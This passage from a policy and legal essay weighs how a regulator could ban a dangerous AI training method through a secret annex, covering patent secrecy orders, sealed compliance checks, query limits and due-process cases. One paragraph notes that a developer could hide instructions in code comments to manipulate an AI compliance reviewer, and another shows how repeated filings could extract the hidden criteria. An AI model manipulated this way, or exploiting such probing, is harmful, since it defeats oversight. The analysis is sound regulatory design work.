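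To measure commercial use, Gross searched five editions of the Du Pont chemical company's catalogue for 572 new chemical terms. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. This evidence comes from one company, and its customers may have found substitutes.

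Secrecy also appears to have worked. Gross tracked how often new words from patent titles appeared in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents did not become more common than words from open patents until 1945, when most of the orders ended.

But a spy or a foreign laboratory can learn a method without printing its name, so the word counts cannot show who knew about it. Military classification also protected many of the same projects, and most of the orders lasted only a few years. An AI researcher in peacetime can post a method online in minutes. The study is therefore of little use in predicting whether an order would keep Method M secret.

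This evidence is more useful for judging the harm an order would do. An order would be meant to discourage follow-on work on Method M, so only the loss of harmless related research should count as harm. Gross's results suggest that small firms without government customers would bear most of that loss.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor there, had invented. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order by letter. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the letter gave no reason or end date and did not mention any way to appeal.

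Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. The Patent Office told them the Army was responsible. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that government files later showed the NSA was behind the order and the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy. When their attorneys made no progress, the inventors took the story to *Science*, which published it on 8 September 1978.

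The press widely covered protests over both cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October. The timing suggests that publicity got the orders lifted after official channels had not, at least for Nicolai's group.

A secrecy order can hide an invention while drawing attention to its inventor. In 1978, newspaper readers learned that the government was worried about civilian encryption, which was already a well-known subject. A public dispute over an AI training method could reveal more because it would lead developers to the inventor's earlier papers, as would a notice that the government had classified a laboratory's work.

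Academic work can also spread before an order arrives. Davida had six months to discuss the device with colleagues and students. According to Nestor, the NSA's director said in 1979 that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if the individual had published in academic journals. US law lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply for a patent, so academics often publish first.

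The NSA then tried a voluntary scheme, inviting cryptographers to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. By 1982 it had handled about 46 papers, raised concerns about two, and resolved both with the authors. Davida had opposed the plan, partly because he feared it would become compulsory. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough could still get published. The scheme was also easier to run than an AI version would be, because cryptography then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than a hundred papers a year.

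### Would an order stop Method M?

If a laboratory applied for a patent on Method M, a secrecy order would work well because it would go to people who already knew the method and could cite the application without mentioning A, B or C. A notice served on a company that has already filed its plans has the same advantages.

Most laboratories would never trigger a secrecy order because they tend to keep training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents, which require them to publish the details. The risk of an order would give them another reason not to apply. Like the secrecy rule for nuclear data, an order forbids disclosing a method but not using it.

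The right to compensation might not help either, because it depends on the application being patentable. US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which rules out some mathematical and software methods.

### A confidential filing before the run

A regulator could create its own trigger by requiring developers to describe large runs in advance:

> Anyone planning a training run of more than D FLOP must file a confidential description of its data, training signal, model design and size at least thirty days before the run starts. The regulator may forbid the run, forbid disclosure of the description, or both.

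Suppose a company files a plan to apply A to B at twice size C. A cleared screener compares the plan with the restricted annex, finds a match and refers the plan to government scientists. If they agree that it matches, the regulator issues an order that cites the filing number. The order lapses after a year unless the regulator makes a new written finding.

The drafter must also decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Letting the run start would protect companies from a slow regulator, but Method M could then get through in a busy month. Making companies wait is safer, provided the regulator has enough staff. The Patent Office took six months to send Davida's order, which would be far too slow for most AI projects.

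Screening works best for dangers that the government already knows about. If a company files an unfamiliar combination that turns out to be as dangerous as Method M, a screener working from a list will probably approve it. The filing would still leave a record, so the regulator could find the cause later and warn anyone else who had filed something similar. The system would miss small experiments below D and builders who ignored it. Companies could also probe the annex with repeated filings, as they could with advance rulings.

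### Costs, payment and who decides

The workload depends mainly on the compute threshold, D. A threshold of 10²² FLOP, which small companies can afford, could bring in many thousands of filings a year, while one of 10²⁶ FLOP might bring in a few dozen. Basic screening need not take many people. A former patents commissioner, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), said that secrecy work involves "only a few dozen" of about 10,000 employees in an office that receives some 600,000 applications a year. Training plans would be harder to screen than patent applications, because engineers often change them after seeing early results. A company would need approval for a range of settings or have to file again when its plan changed.

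The main burden on developers is delay. A company that pays $2 million a month for chips would lose that much if they sat idle for thirty days. It could avoid most of the loss by filing while its engineers were still preparing the data.

Compensation should be simpler than under patent law. The regulator could refund documented preparation costs and add a fixed payment for silence, so that nobody would have to prove lost profits. The payment should be modest, because a large one would encourage people to seek secrecy orders. In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), an inventor who claimed to have a cheap way to enrich uranium asked the government to make his patent application secret. When it refused, he sued, and later added a demand for $500 million.

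Who decides matters as much as the procedure. Defence agencies have the expertise, but they also have their own interests. The NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes, so it had reason to dislike strong encryption whether or not a particular device was dangerous. An agency that wanted Method M for itself could use a secrecy order to keep it from others. A civilian regulator could instead decide on the agency's advice and record its reasons in a file that cleared reviewers could inspect.

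During the Second World War, any of four reviewing agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it early. An official at the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. An AI law could reverse this by letting one agency stop a run for sixty days and requiring a second to agree to anything longer. But a sceptical second agency could release a method that really was dangerous.

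## Checking compliance without revealing the criteria

A regulator that keeps the description of Method M in a restricted annex still has to find out whether anyone is using the method. It can't show most developers the entry, and developers don't want outsiders to read their training code. For each large run, the regulator needs to know whether the planned configuration matches an entry in the annex and whether the developer then followed that plan.

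### Cleared inspectors on site

The simplest solution is to have an inspector with a security clearance study the secret annex, visit the laboratory and read its confidential code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists resident auditors among 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. The precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have an easier job, because they would compare code with a list of permitted techniques.

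An inspector can give away Method M by what she looks at. If she opens only the files on type B data and asks four questions about signal A, the engineers will notice. Inspectors should therefore examine the same records and ask the same questions at every laboratory. They should also read the code on each laboratory's machines, so no copy leaves the building. This could work for five or ten large companies, but not for thousands of small ones.

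### Advance rulings

For an advance ruling, a cleared examiner at the regulator's office compares the developer's confidential filing with the annex. The developer never sees the annex entry, and the examiner sees a description instead of the code.

Both sides need to know what a ruling covers. For example, it might cover any run in the next six months that uses the filed signal and data and does not exceed the filed size. Adding a new kind of data would require a new ruling. The ruling should also protect a developer who relied on it if the examiner made a mistake.

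Scher proposes a similar filing for research plans, mainly to prevent accidents. The filing would also make it harder for violators to plead ignorance, since anyone caught doing forbidden research would have either received approval by mistake or avoided filing. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review medical research in advance. Their reviews are slow, but software could speed up reviews of AI research.

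A ruling covers only what the developer wrote down. The developer could describe harmless data and then train on something else, so the regulator also needs a way to examine the code or the training run.

### A sealed software check

A sealed check replaces the examiner with a program that neither side can watch. The program runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that fingerprint before sending its secret, to confirm which program will handle the secret.

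In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this approach in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The pilot used software from the non-profit OpenMined. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked. Google supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supplied unpublished test prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Both the model and the prompts went into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI received the model's responses but could not see its weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

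OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model, so it protected no secrets.

The system also lets each side hide parts of its code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. But Google could not rewrite all of Gemini's software to use listed functions, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google also ran the cloud service and the system that verified the enclave. A regulator checking a company that might cheat would need an independent host.

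The pilot tested a finished model, not training code. For Method M, the regulator could publish the comparison program and submit the annex entry as encrypted data, as AVERI did with its prompts. The developer would submit its training code, a sample of its data and the planned size. The only output would be "proceed" or "wait for review".

The comparison is hard because engineers can write signal A into a program in thousands of ways. A simple text search would miss most of them, so the checker probably has to be an AI model that understands code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) describes such a model acting as a trusted third party. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data unsafely. The model reads the company's code, and the system lets it answer only "YES" or "NO".

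In that example, the company and the regulator both approve the question. A developer being checked for Method M could approve only a general instruction, such as "compare this code with the sealed list". It would have to trust that the list contains dangerous methods and not, say, a search for a trade secret that some agency wants. Cleared reviewers from outside the regulator could inspect the list and sign its fingerprint, and the enclave could reject any list without their signature.

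*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype of a sealed model. Duddu and He found that an enclave alone isn't enough, because a model can repeat or paraphrase secrets in its answers. Restricting the output to two fixed phrases removes most of that problem, although the time the check takes could still reveal something. Purely cryptographic methods could avoid relying on the chip, but Duddu and He report that these take hundreds of seconds to produce each token, or piece of a word.

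An AI reviewer can also make mistakes or be tricked. Scher suggests having an AI review code and report only its findings about compliance, but warns that inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens every time and that nobody can manipulate the reviewer. For example, a developer might hide instructions to the reviewer in its code comments.

### Detectors built from government secrets

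The US National Nuclear Security Administration has already helped Anthropic turn sensitive knowledge into a detector. After a year of testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, the agency gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development, written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones.

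Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or customers' conversations. Anthropic wrote artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, and the agency confirmed which ones the classifier should flag. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then used it on a share of real conversations, where it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East. A second program that analysed related conversations together correctly classified these as harmless.

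The classifier scans conversations for signs that its developer knows. A regulator could use the same approach for Method M only if it could describe signs that were safe to share, such as the wider class of 24 combinations. A developer could then build a detector for those signs into its own training software.

Some image software contains a banknote detector whose workings are hidden even from the companies that install it. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that a group of central banks commissioned the system, which stops Photoshop from opening detailed images of banknotes. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the banks gave software companies the code for free, and that confidentiality agreements covered how many companies used it. Adobe reportedly received no technical details. The banks' group, the CBCDG, says in its *Frequently Asked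 Questions* that independent testers confirmed that the detector does not affect users' privacy.

The banknote detector could look for a hidden mark that central banks print on their notes, but a Method M detector would have no equivalent because nobody can mark every copy of a training method. A detector on the developer's own computer would also allow unlimited private tests, so someone could keep changing a training script until the detector stopped flagging it. The regulator should therefore run a hidden-list check on machines it controls.

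### Matching against a hidden list

SecureDNA, a free system for companies that make DNA to order, compares customers' orders with a list of hazards while keeping both private. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The company's software cuts each order into short pieces and turns each one into a fingerprint, a code that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. A database then compares those fingerprints with those of known hazards and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

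Fingerprints alone would not protect a short list, because someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible entry and see which ones matched. A computer could do this for all 480 combinations of signals and data types in less than a second. SecureDNA prevents this by making the fingerprint depend on a secret key, which it splits among several servers. The company checking an order scrambles each piece of the order before sending it, so the servers can help calculate the fingerprint without learning what was ordered. The servers also limit how many pieces anyone can check.

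Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the genes. Every denied gene came from a close relative of a listed hazard, so none was a random false alarm. But all the hazards in the database were already public, so the trial did not show whether the system could protect a real secret.

This approach depends on exact matches. A dangerous stretch of DNA has a fixed sequence, and the designers could list likely variants in advance. But changing one variable name in a training script changes its fingerprint, even though the script does the same thing. The approach could work on a standard form in which developers choose their signal and data type from fixed menus, but the regulator would again be relying on the developer's own description.

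In nuclear arms control, an inspector may need to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method in which the warhead's owner secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector then sends neutrons through the test object onto those detectors. If the object is genuine, the image and the negative add up to a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible difference.

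An owner could try to cheat by preparing a negative that matches a fake warhead. The inspector therefore chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the test object and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine. According to slides by Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The 2014 results came from calculations. In a later experiment with aluminium and steel cubes, the method clearly detected three of four altered patterns and gave a weaker warning for the fourth. Sandia National Laboratories pointed out in a 2015 review that inspectors must keep track of the genuine warhead between visits, which is difficult in practice.

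The warhead check protects only the owner's secret, because the inspector doesn't have one. It is therefore a better model for checking whether a training run matches an approved plan, which both sides may know about, than for checking it against a hidden annex.

### Checking that the run matches the plan

Most recent work on training code concerns this second step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer reports enough about a training run for a mutually trusted data centre to repeat it. The data centre could then report only whether the result matches. However, the developer's code has to enter the data centre. Repeating an entire frontier run would also double its cost, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers repeating only parts of it.

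*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives a procedure for checking compliance privately. The developer records fingerprints of the model at regular points during training. An enclave later loads one block of the run, repeats its calculations, compares the results with the recorded fingerprints and returns "PASS" or "FAIL".

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested a version that needs less computation on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The software records a small summary of the model after every update and repeats a random sample of updates. On the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the software as without it. The software also produces a certificate that a checker can use to ask whether the run used a particular piece of data.

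Suppose the software repeats one update in a hundred. A developer who falsifies 300 updates then has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Method M needs a long training run, so hiding it would probably mean falsifying far more than 300. But the fast version of the system assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program on its own computers, and a determined cheat would try to.

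A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, would require less trust. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it computationally impractical to prove the whole training process this way, so they prove properties of the finished model instead. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This could help show that a model lacks a known ability, but it could not rule out that someone trained the model with A on B.

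None of these systems compares training code with criteria hidden from the developer. A regulator could combine them with advance rulings. A cleared examiner would compare the training plan with the annex, and the software would then confirm, without using the annex, that the run followed the plan.

A developer could also leave the forbidden run out of its records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could issue private receipts for their work. If the receipts account for a data centre's full capacity and no declared run exceeds the limit, the data centre had no capacity left for a hidden run. Receipts would not reveal a secret data centre, however. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them.

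### What each answer gives away

Every yes-or-no answer tells the applicant something about the annex, even if the check itself is perfectly sealed. A well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose an applicant already suspects a combination and wants to know the size at which the ban starts, which lies somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. If the hidden threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, the questions might go like this:

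| Question | Size of planned run (FLOP) | Answer | Remaining range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ | Allowed | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | Refused | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.16 × 10²⁴ | Refused | 1 to 3.16 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 1.78 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 2.37 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | 2.37 to 3.16 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 2.74 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | 2.74 to 3.16 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 2.94 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | 2.94 to 3.16 × 10²⁴ |

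After seven answers, the applicant knows the threshold to within 10%. If a single plan can include many signals and data types, six more answers are enough to pick out the signal from a list of forty, and another four to pick out the data type from a list of twelve. Seventeen answers could therefore reveal all of Method M to someone who started with only the two lists.

The regulator can make this much harder by answering only identified applicants and counting a company's subsidiaries and partners as one. Limits on questions are useless if the regulator doesn't know who is asking. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romano et al., 2025) describes a weakness of this kind, which a later version of the software fixed.

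A limit of, say, four rulings a year on similar plans would slow the search for the threshold, but it could also hold up a busy laboratory. The regulator could allow more rulings if the applicant shows that its plans are real, for example with a contract for the chips, the data already in hand and a signed statement from a senior manager. Someone searching for the threshold would then have to pay for preparations they didn't need.

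Coarse answers also help. If the real danger starts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP but the regulator refuses every run of A on B above 10²⁴, no number of questions will reveal the exact figure. This would also block some harmless runs between the two sizes. The regulator should also send every answer after the same number of days, because a slow approval would suggest that a plan came close to an entry.

These measures slow down a single applicant, but companies can still compare the answers they receive. A regulator should assume that a patient group of companies will eventually learn something about the annex, and should check old filings for similar questions.

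### Why most alarms will be false

Prohibited runs should be rare, so even with an accurate checker, most flagged runs will be harmless. Suppose developers submit 10,000 runs a year, of which 5 are prohibited. A checker that detects 95% of prohibited runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 105 runs, of which about 100 would be harmless.

- Correct flags: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
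- Share of flags that are correct: 4.75 ÷ 104.7 = about 4.5%

A regulator that treated each flag as proof would be wrong about 21 times out of 22. But 105 flags a year is about two a week, which is a manageable number to review. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 4.5 correct flags and one false alarm a year, so about 82% of the remaining flags would be correct. Together, the two checks would miss one prohibited run every two years, instead of one every four with the first check alone. In practice, they would probably make some of the same mistakes, which is a reason to have a person do the second one.

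Small tests are a poor measure of false alarms at this scale. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts to test its nuclear classifier. If the published accuracy figures come from those prompts, only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have had a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. Before using a checker for Method M, the regulator should test it on thousands of ordinary training runs.

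### What to tell a flagged developer

The first message should say which filing is on hold, when the regulator will decide and whom to contact. It should also say that a hold is not an accusation and that most held runs turn out to be harmless. Because so few flags are correct, this message reveals little about the annex. The regulator could make it reveal even less by holding some runs at random.

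Developers care more about a quick review than an explanation, because idle chips are expensive. If the run is harmless, the regulator should let it continue and reimburse documented costs, without revealing what triggered the review.

If the examiner confirms a match, the regulator should forbid the run by citing the developer's own filing, and say how far the ban extends. An order such as "You may not combine this data with this training signal at any size above D" is enough for an honest developer to avoid repeating the mistake. The developer will learn that the combination matters, but it had already planned to use that combination. The regulator should share the reason and the exact threshold only with a cleared representative of the developer, and tell the developer how to appeal.

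There is less reason to withhold the explanation when the entry is already public. SecureDNA shows customers which parts of an order match a public hazard, and Baum and colleagues describe tokens that let approved laboratories order listed material for research. An AI regulator could similarly permit a safety laboratory to study Method M, and the checker would then let the laboratory's approved runs proceed.

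## Fair notice, a hearing and the courts

When a regulator forbids a training run under a restricted annex, the developer may believe the regulator has made a mistake. A developer that goes ahead anyway may face prison under a text it has never read. Courts must then decide whether the developer could have known what the law required, and how much of the government's case it may see. American courts have tolerated unpublished rules and secret evidence in civil cases but are much stricter in criminal ones. European courts have often been stricter in civil cases too.

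### King Rex's secret code

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the best-known argument that people must be able to know the law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He tells of a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex writes a code and decides cases by it, but keeps the text a state secret. His subjects complain that they cannot know the rules that will decide their cases. Rex also makes rules retroactive, changes them too often and does not apply them as announced. Fuller thought that a system that failed completely in any one of the eight ways would not be a legal system.

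Fuller thought publishing laws was worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred read them, partly because others follow the example of people who know the law. The public can also criticise a published law and check whether officials follow it. Nobody outside the regulator could do either with a restricted annex. If an official let one company use A with B but refused another, outsiders could not check either decision against the text.

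Served notices do better by Fuller's standard. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists Rex's second failure as a failure to publicise the rules, "or at least to make available to the affected party" those he must observe. Delivering the text to each company that must obey it would meet the weaker requirement. But *Publicity and the Rule of Law* argues that publicity means common knowledge, so each person must know the rule and also know that others know it. A laboratory that receives a notice about Method M can't tell whether its competitors have received one, and may suspect that it alone is giving up a useful method. If every company in the same position faces the same prohibition, the regulator could tell each of them so without naming the others.

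Fuller's critic H. L. A. Hart thought a rule counts as law if it passes the tests that officials use to recognise law. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) gives the example of a bill that Congress passes and the President signs. On Hart's view, a secret annex adopted under a proper statute could be valid law. The drafter would still face the practical problem that the annex could not guide anyone who was unable to read it.

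### Rules for citizens and rules for officials

*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984), an article about criminal law, offers a more promising defence of the annex. It separates conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to respond. Dan-Cohen imagines a world in which the public and officials occupy separate soundproof rooms and hear only their own rules, a condition he calls acoustic separation. The public hears that certain acts are crimes. Judges also hear that they should not punish someone who committed one under a serious threat, a defence called duress. Nobody can plan to rely on a defence they have never heard of, so judges can be merciful without weakening deterrence.

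Dan-Cohen argues that real societies have partial acoustic separation, because some legal messages are more likely to reach officials than the public. He offers this as an interpretation of existing law and says he is not endorsing it. He also acknowledges that people might guess the secret decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. A company could probe an annex in the same way, by making repeated filings.

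His argument works for Method M only if the annex is a decision rule. If the public rule forbids unapproved runs above D FLOP, and the annex tells examiners which applications to refuse, a developer can obey the law without knowing what the annex contains. But the split version of the Method M rule also forbids "using a configuration listed in the Annex", which makes the annex a conduct rule that most developers can't read. The drafter should remove that prohibition and punish only people who start a run without applying for approval or after being refused.

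The secret rule must also be more lenient than the public one. In the duress example, as Dan-Cohen observes, people are unlikely to complain about escaping a punishment they expected. A harsher secret rule would punish people who had fully complied with the public one. The public rule should therefore restrict at least as much as the annex does.

Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replied that a system with acoustic separation would be unjust and would do more harm than good in the long run. He thought it plausibly described a totalitarian regime, and cited the Soviet offence of "parasitism", whose vague wording could deter many acts that the law might not cover. People who don't know where a legal boundary lies stay well away from it, even when that means giving up lawful acts. If the rule were secretly lenient, a court would eventually acquit a start-up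 that had only come close to the boundary, but the start-up might lose its investors before the trial. An approval requirement reduces this problem if the regulator answers quickly, because the company can ask first.

### Vague laws and unpublished ones

In the United States, a criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification, because the law did not make clear what would qualify. A ban on training methods that pose "an unacceptable risk to public safety" would have the same weakness.

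The objection to the annex entry for Method M is that the accused could not read it, even though it states exactly what is forbidden. This is arguably worse than vagueness, because someone facing a vague law can at least ask a lawyer what it probably means.

In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction under a public law because nothing showed that the defendant knew, or probably knew, of the duty it imposed. Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register with the police, and Virginia Lambert, who had lived there for years, had not done so. The Court compared her position to that of someone facing a law printed too small to read. Later courts have applied *Lambert* narrowly, mainly to people who had no reason to suspect that a legal duty existed. A company about to start a very large training run has good reason to check for legal duties, but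 a student training a small model may not.

Federal agencies must also publish their general rules in the Federal Register. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), an unpublished rule can't adversely affect anyone except a person with "actual and timely notice of the terms". That exception covers a company that was served with the text and signed for it before starting a run. A letter that disclosed only the existence of a secret annex would probably not be enough, since the company would not know the annex's terms.

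The same section exempts properly classified material, so the government could argue that it did not have to publish a classified annex. But the Constitution also requires fair notice, and Congress cannot waive that requirement, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the defendant had some way of knowing what the law required.

### An airport rule that passengers could not read

In a case about identity checks, a federal appeals court decided what counts as notice of a secret rule. On 4 July 2002, John Gilmore tried to fly east from Oakland and then from San Francisco. He refused to show identification at either airport and refused the more thorough search that staff offered instead. Some employees told him the requirement was government law, and one called it airline policy. A member of United's security staff said it came from government directives, which staff could not show him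 and which changed as often as weekly.

Gilmore sued, arguing that the government had penalised him under a law he had never seen. At first the government would not confirm that the requirement existed. The appeals judges read the directive in private. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales*, Paez (2006) wrote for the court that the directive set clear standards and that Gilmore had actual notice, because he had learned what to do from airline employees and a sign at United's counter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

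The decision gives little support for imprisoning anyone under an unpublished text. Paez distinguished *Kolender* because Gilmore faced no criminal penalty and could lose only his flight. The opinion also does not discuss section 552(a)(1), so it leaves open whether an airline clerk's summary counts as notice of a rule's "terms".

The airport rule was also easier to explain than a ban on Method M. Gilmore knew everything he had to do from "Show identification or accept a search", even though he couldn't read the government's detailed instructions to airlines. An engineer who reads "Do not combine A with B" learns how to comply but also what to try. An AI regulator can copy the airport approach only by giving an instruction that leaves out the method, such as "ask before any run above D" or "do not start the run in your filing of 3 March".

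### Seeing the government's reasons

A company that loses permission to do something also needs to know why. In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, stopped construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the order had deprived Ralls of property without due process.

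According to the National Law Review, the court required the government "at the least" to tell Ralls about the decision, show it the unclassified information behind the decision and let it respond. The court also held that Ralls kept these rights even though it had not made a voluntary filing with CFIUS before the purchase.

The ruling was narrow. Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014) notes that the government could still withhold classified evidence. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* adds that Ralls could not challenge the President's finding that the purchase threatened national security.

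These limits would make the ruling much less useful to a developer accused of planning Method M. The unclassified file might contain only the developer's application and some letters, while the tests linking A and B to ability Z would be secret. An agency could also reduce what it had to disclose by classifying more. Congress could prevent this by requiring an unclassified summary of the reasons for every refusal and having the judge compare it with the secret file.

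### When the hearing has to come first

Sometimes the government must hold a hearing before it acts. Mark and Scher explain that courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be liable. In emergencies, however, courts let officials act first. A city may seize diseased food and hear the owner's objections later.

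For AI, this approach favours a short hold followed by a prompt hearing. Since most of a software checker's flags would be false alarms, a regulator that revoked licences on flags alone would usually be wrong. A hold of a few days would harm the developer much less than losing its licence, and an examiner could correct most of the mistakes in that time.

Mark and Scher also advise legislators to state when a developer becomes entitled to continue. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), due process protects a benefit only if the person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of receiving it. A developer with an approved plan therefore has a stronger case than one whose application is still pending. Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless renewed, to avoid creating an indefinite entitlement. The regulator could also state in each approval that new evidence of danger may end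 it early.

### A crime that people can avoid committing

Given these cases, a drafter should limit criminal punishment to people who knew about the approval rule or had received an order. An offence for Method M might read:

> No person shall start or continue a training run of more than D FLOP, knowing that the run requires approval and has not received it, or knowing that the regulator has forbidden it. An order forbidding a run must identify the run by the developer's own filing, state how far the prohibition extends, and explain how to comply and appeal.

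As in *McFadden*, the defendant would not have to know why the run was illegal. An engineer who had never heard of the approval rule would not go to prison, although the regulator could still stop the run. An engineer who refused to open the regulator's letters could still be convicted, because courts usually treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

The order must also be clear enough that an honest engineer who has read nothing else can tell whether a planned training run is legal. An order that said only "Certain configurations raise national security concerns" would fail that test, and a company that received it could reasonably say it had no notice of what was banned.

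### Heinrich's tennis racquets

On 25 September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded anyway, and staff ordered him off the plane. A published EU regulation of 2002 prohibited bludgeons, including "billy clubs, baseball clubs or similar instruments". In 2003 the European Commission added more detailed measures in an annex that only authorised people could read. The Austrian authorities relied on both to keep the racquets out of the cabin.

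In the preamble to a 2004 amendment, the Commission acknowledged that passengers needed a public list of prohibited items, but it kept the amended annex secret too. Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court of Justice on the case as Advocate General, considered this intolerable. *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-345/06* (2008) recommended declaring the regulation non-existent because the Commission had persistently and deliberately failed to publish the annex.

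The judges did not go that far. The European Court of Justice's *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) held that the annex could not impose binding obligations on individuals. People must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are, and the Court applied the same principle to companies. The Court never established whether the annex mentioned tennis racquets. Its press release, *A List of Articles Prohibited on Board Aeroplanes Cannot Be Enforced* (2009), explains that the 2004 preamble implied that the Commission had changed the list.

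The ruling left room for some secrecy. The 2002 regulation let the Commission withhold tests for screening equipment, detailed procedures containing sensitive information and criteria for exemptions. The Commission conceded that a list of prohibited items fit none of these categories. The Court did not decide whether a regulation could ever lawfully go unpublished. Governments still had to keep dangerous items off aircraft after the ruling. The result resembles Dan-Cohen's distinction, because officials could have secret instructions for searching bags as long as passengers could read the list of prohibited items.

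An EU regulator could probably give its examiners secret criteria for recognising Method M if the legislation clearly allowed it, but the regulator could not punish a developer for using a configuration on an unpublished list. Having national governments impose the ban would not remove the need to publish, because the Court required both the national measures and the EU regulation behind them to be published.

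A decision addressed to one company would be safer, because under the EU treaties it takes effect when the company receives it, without publication. The EU could therefore publish the approval requirement and send refusals privately.

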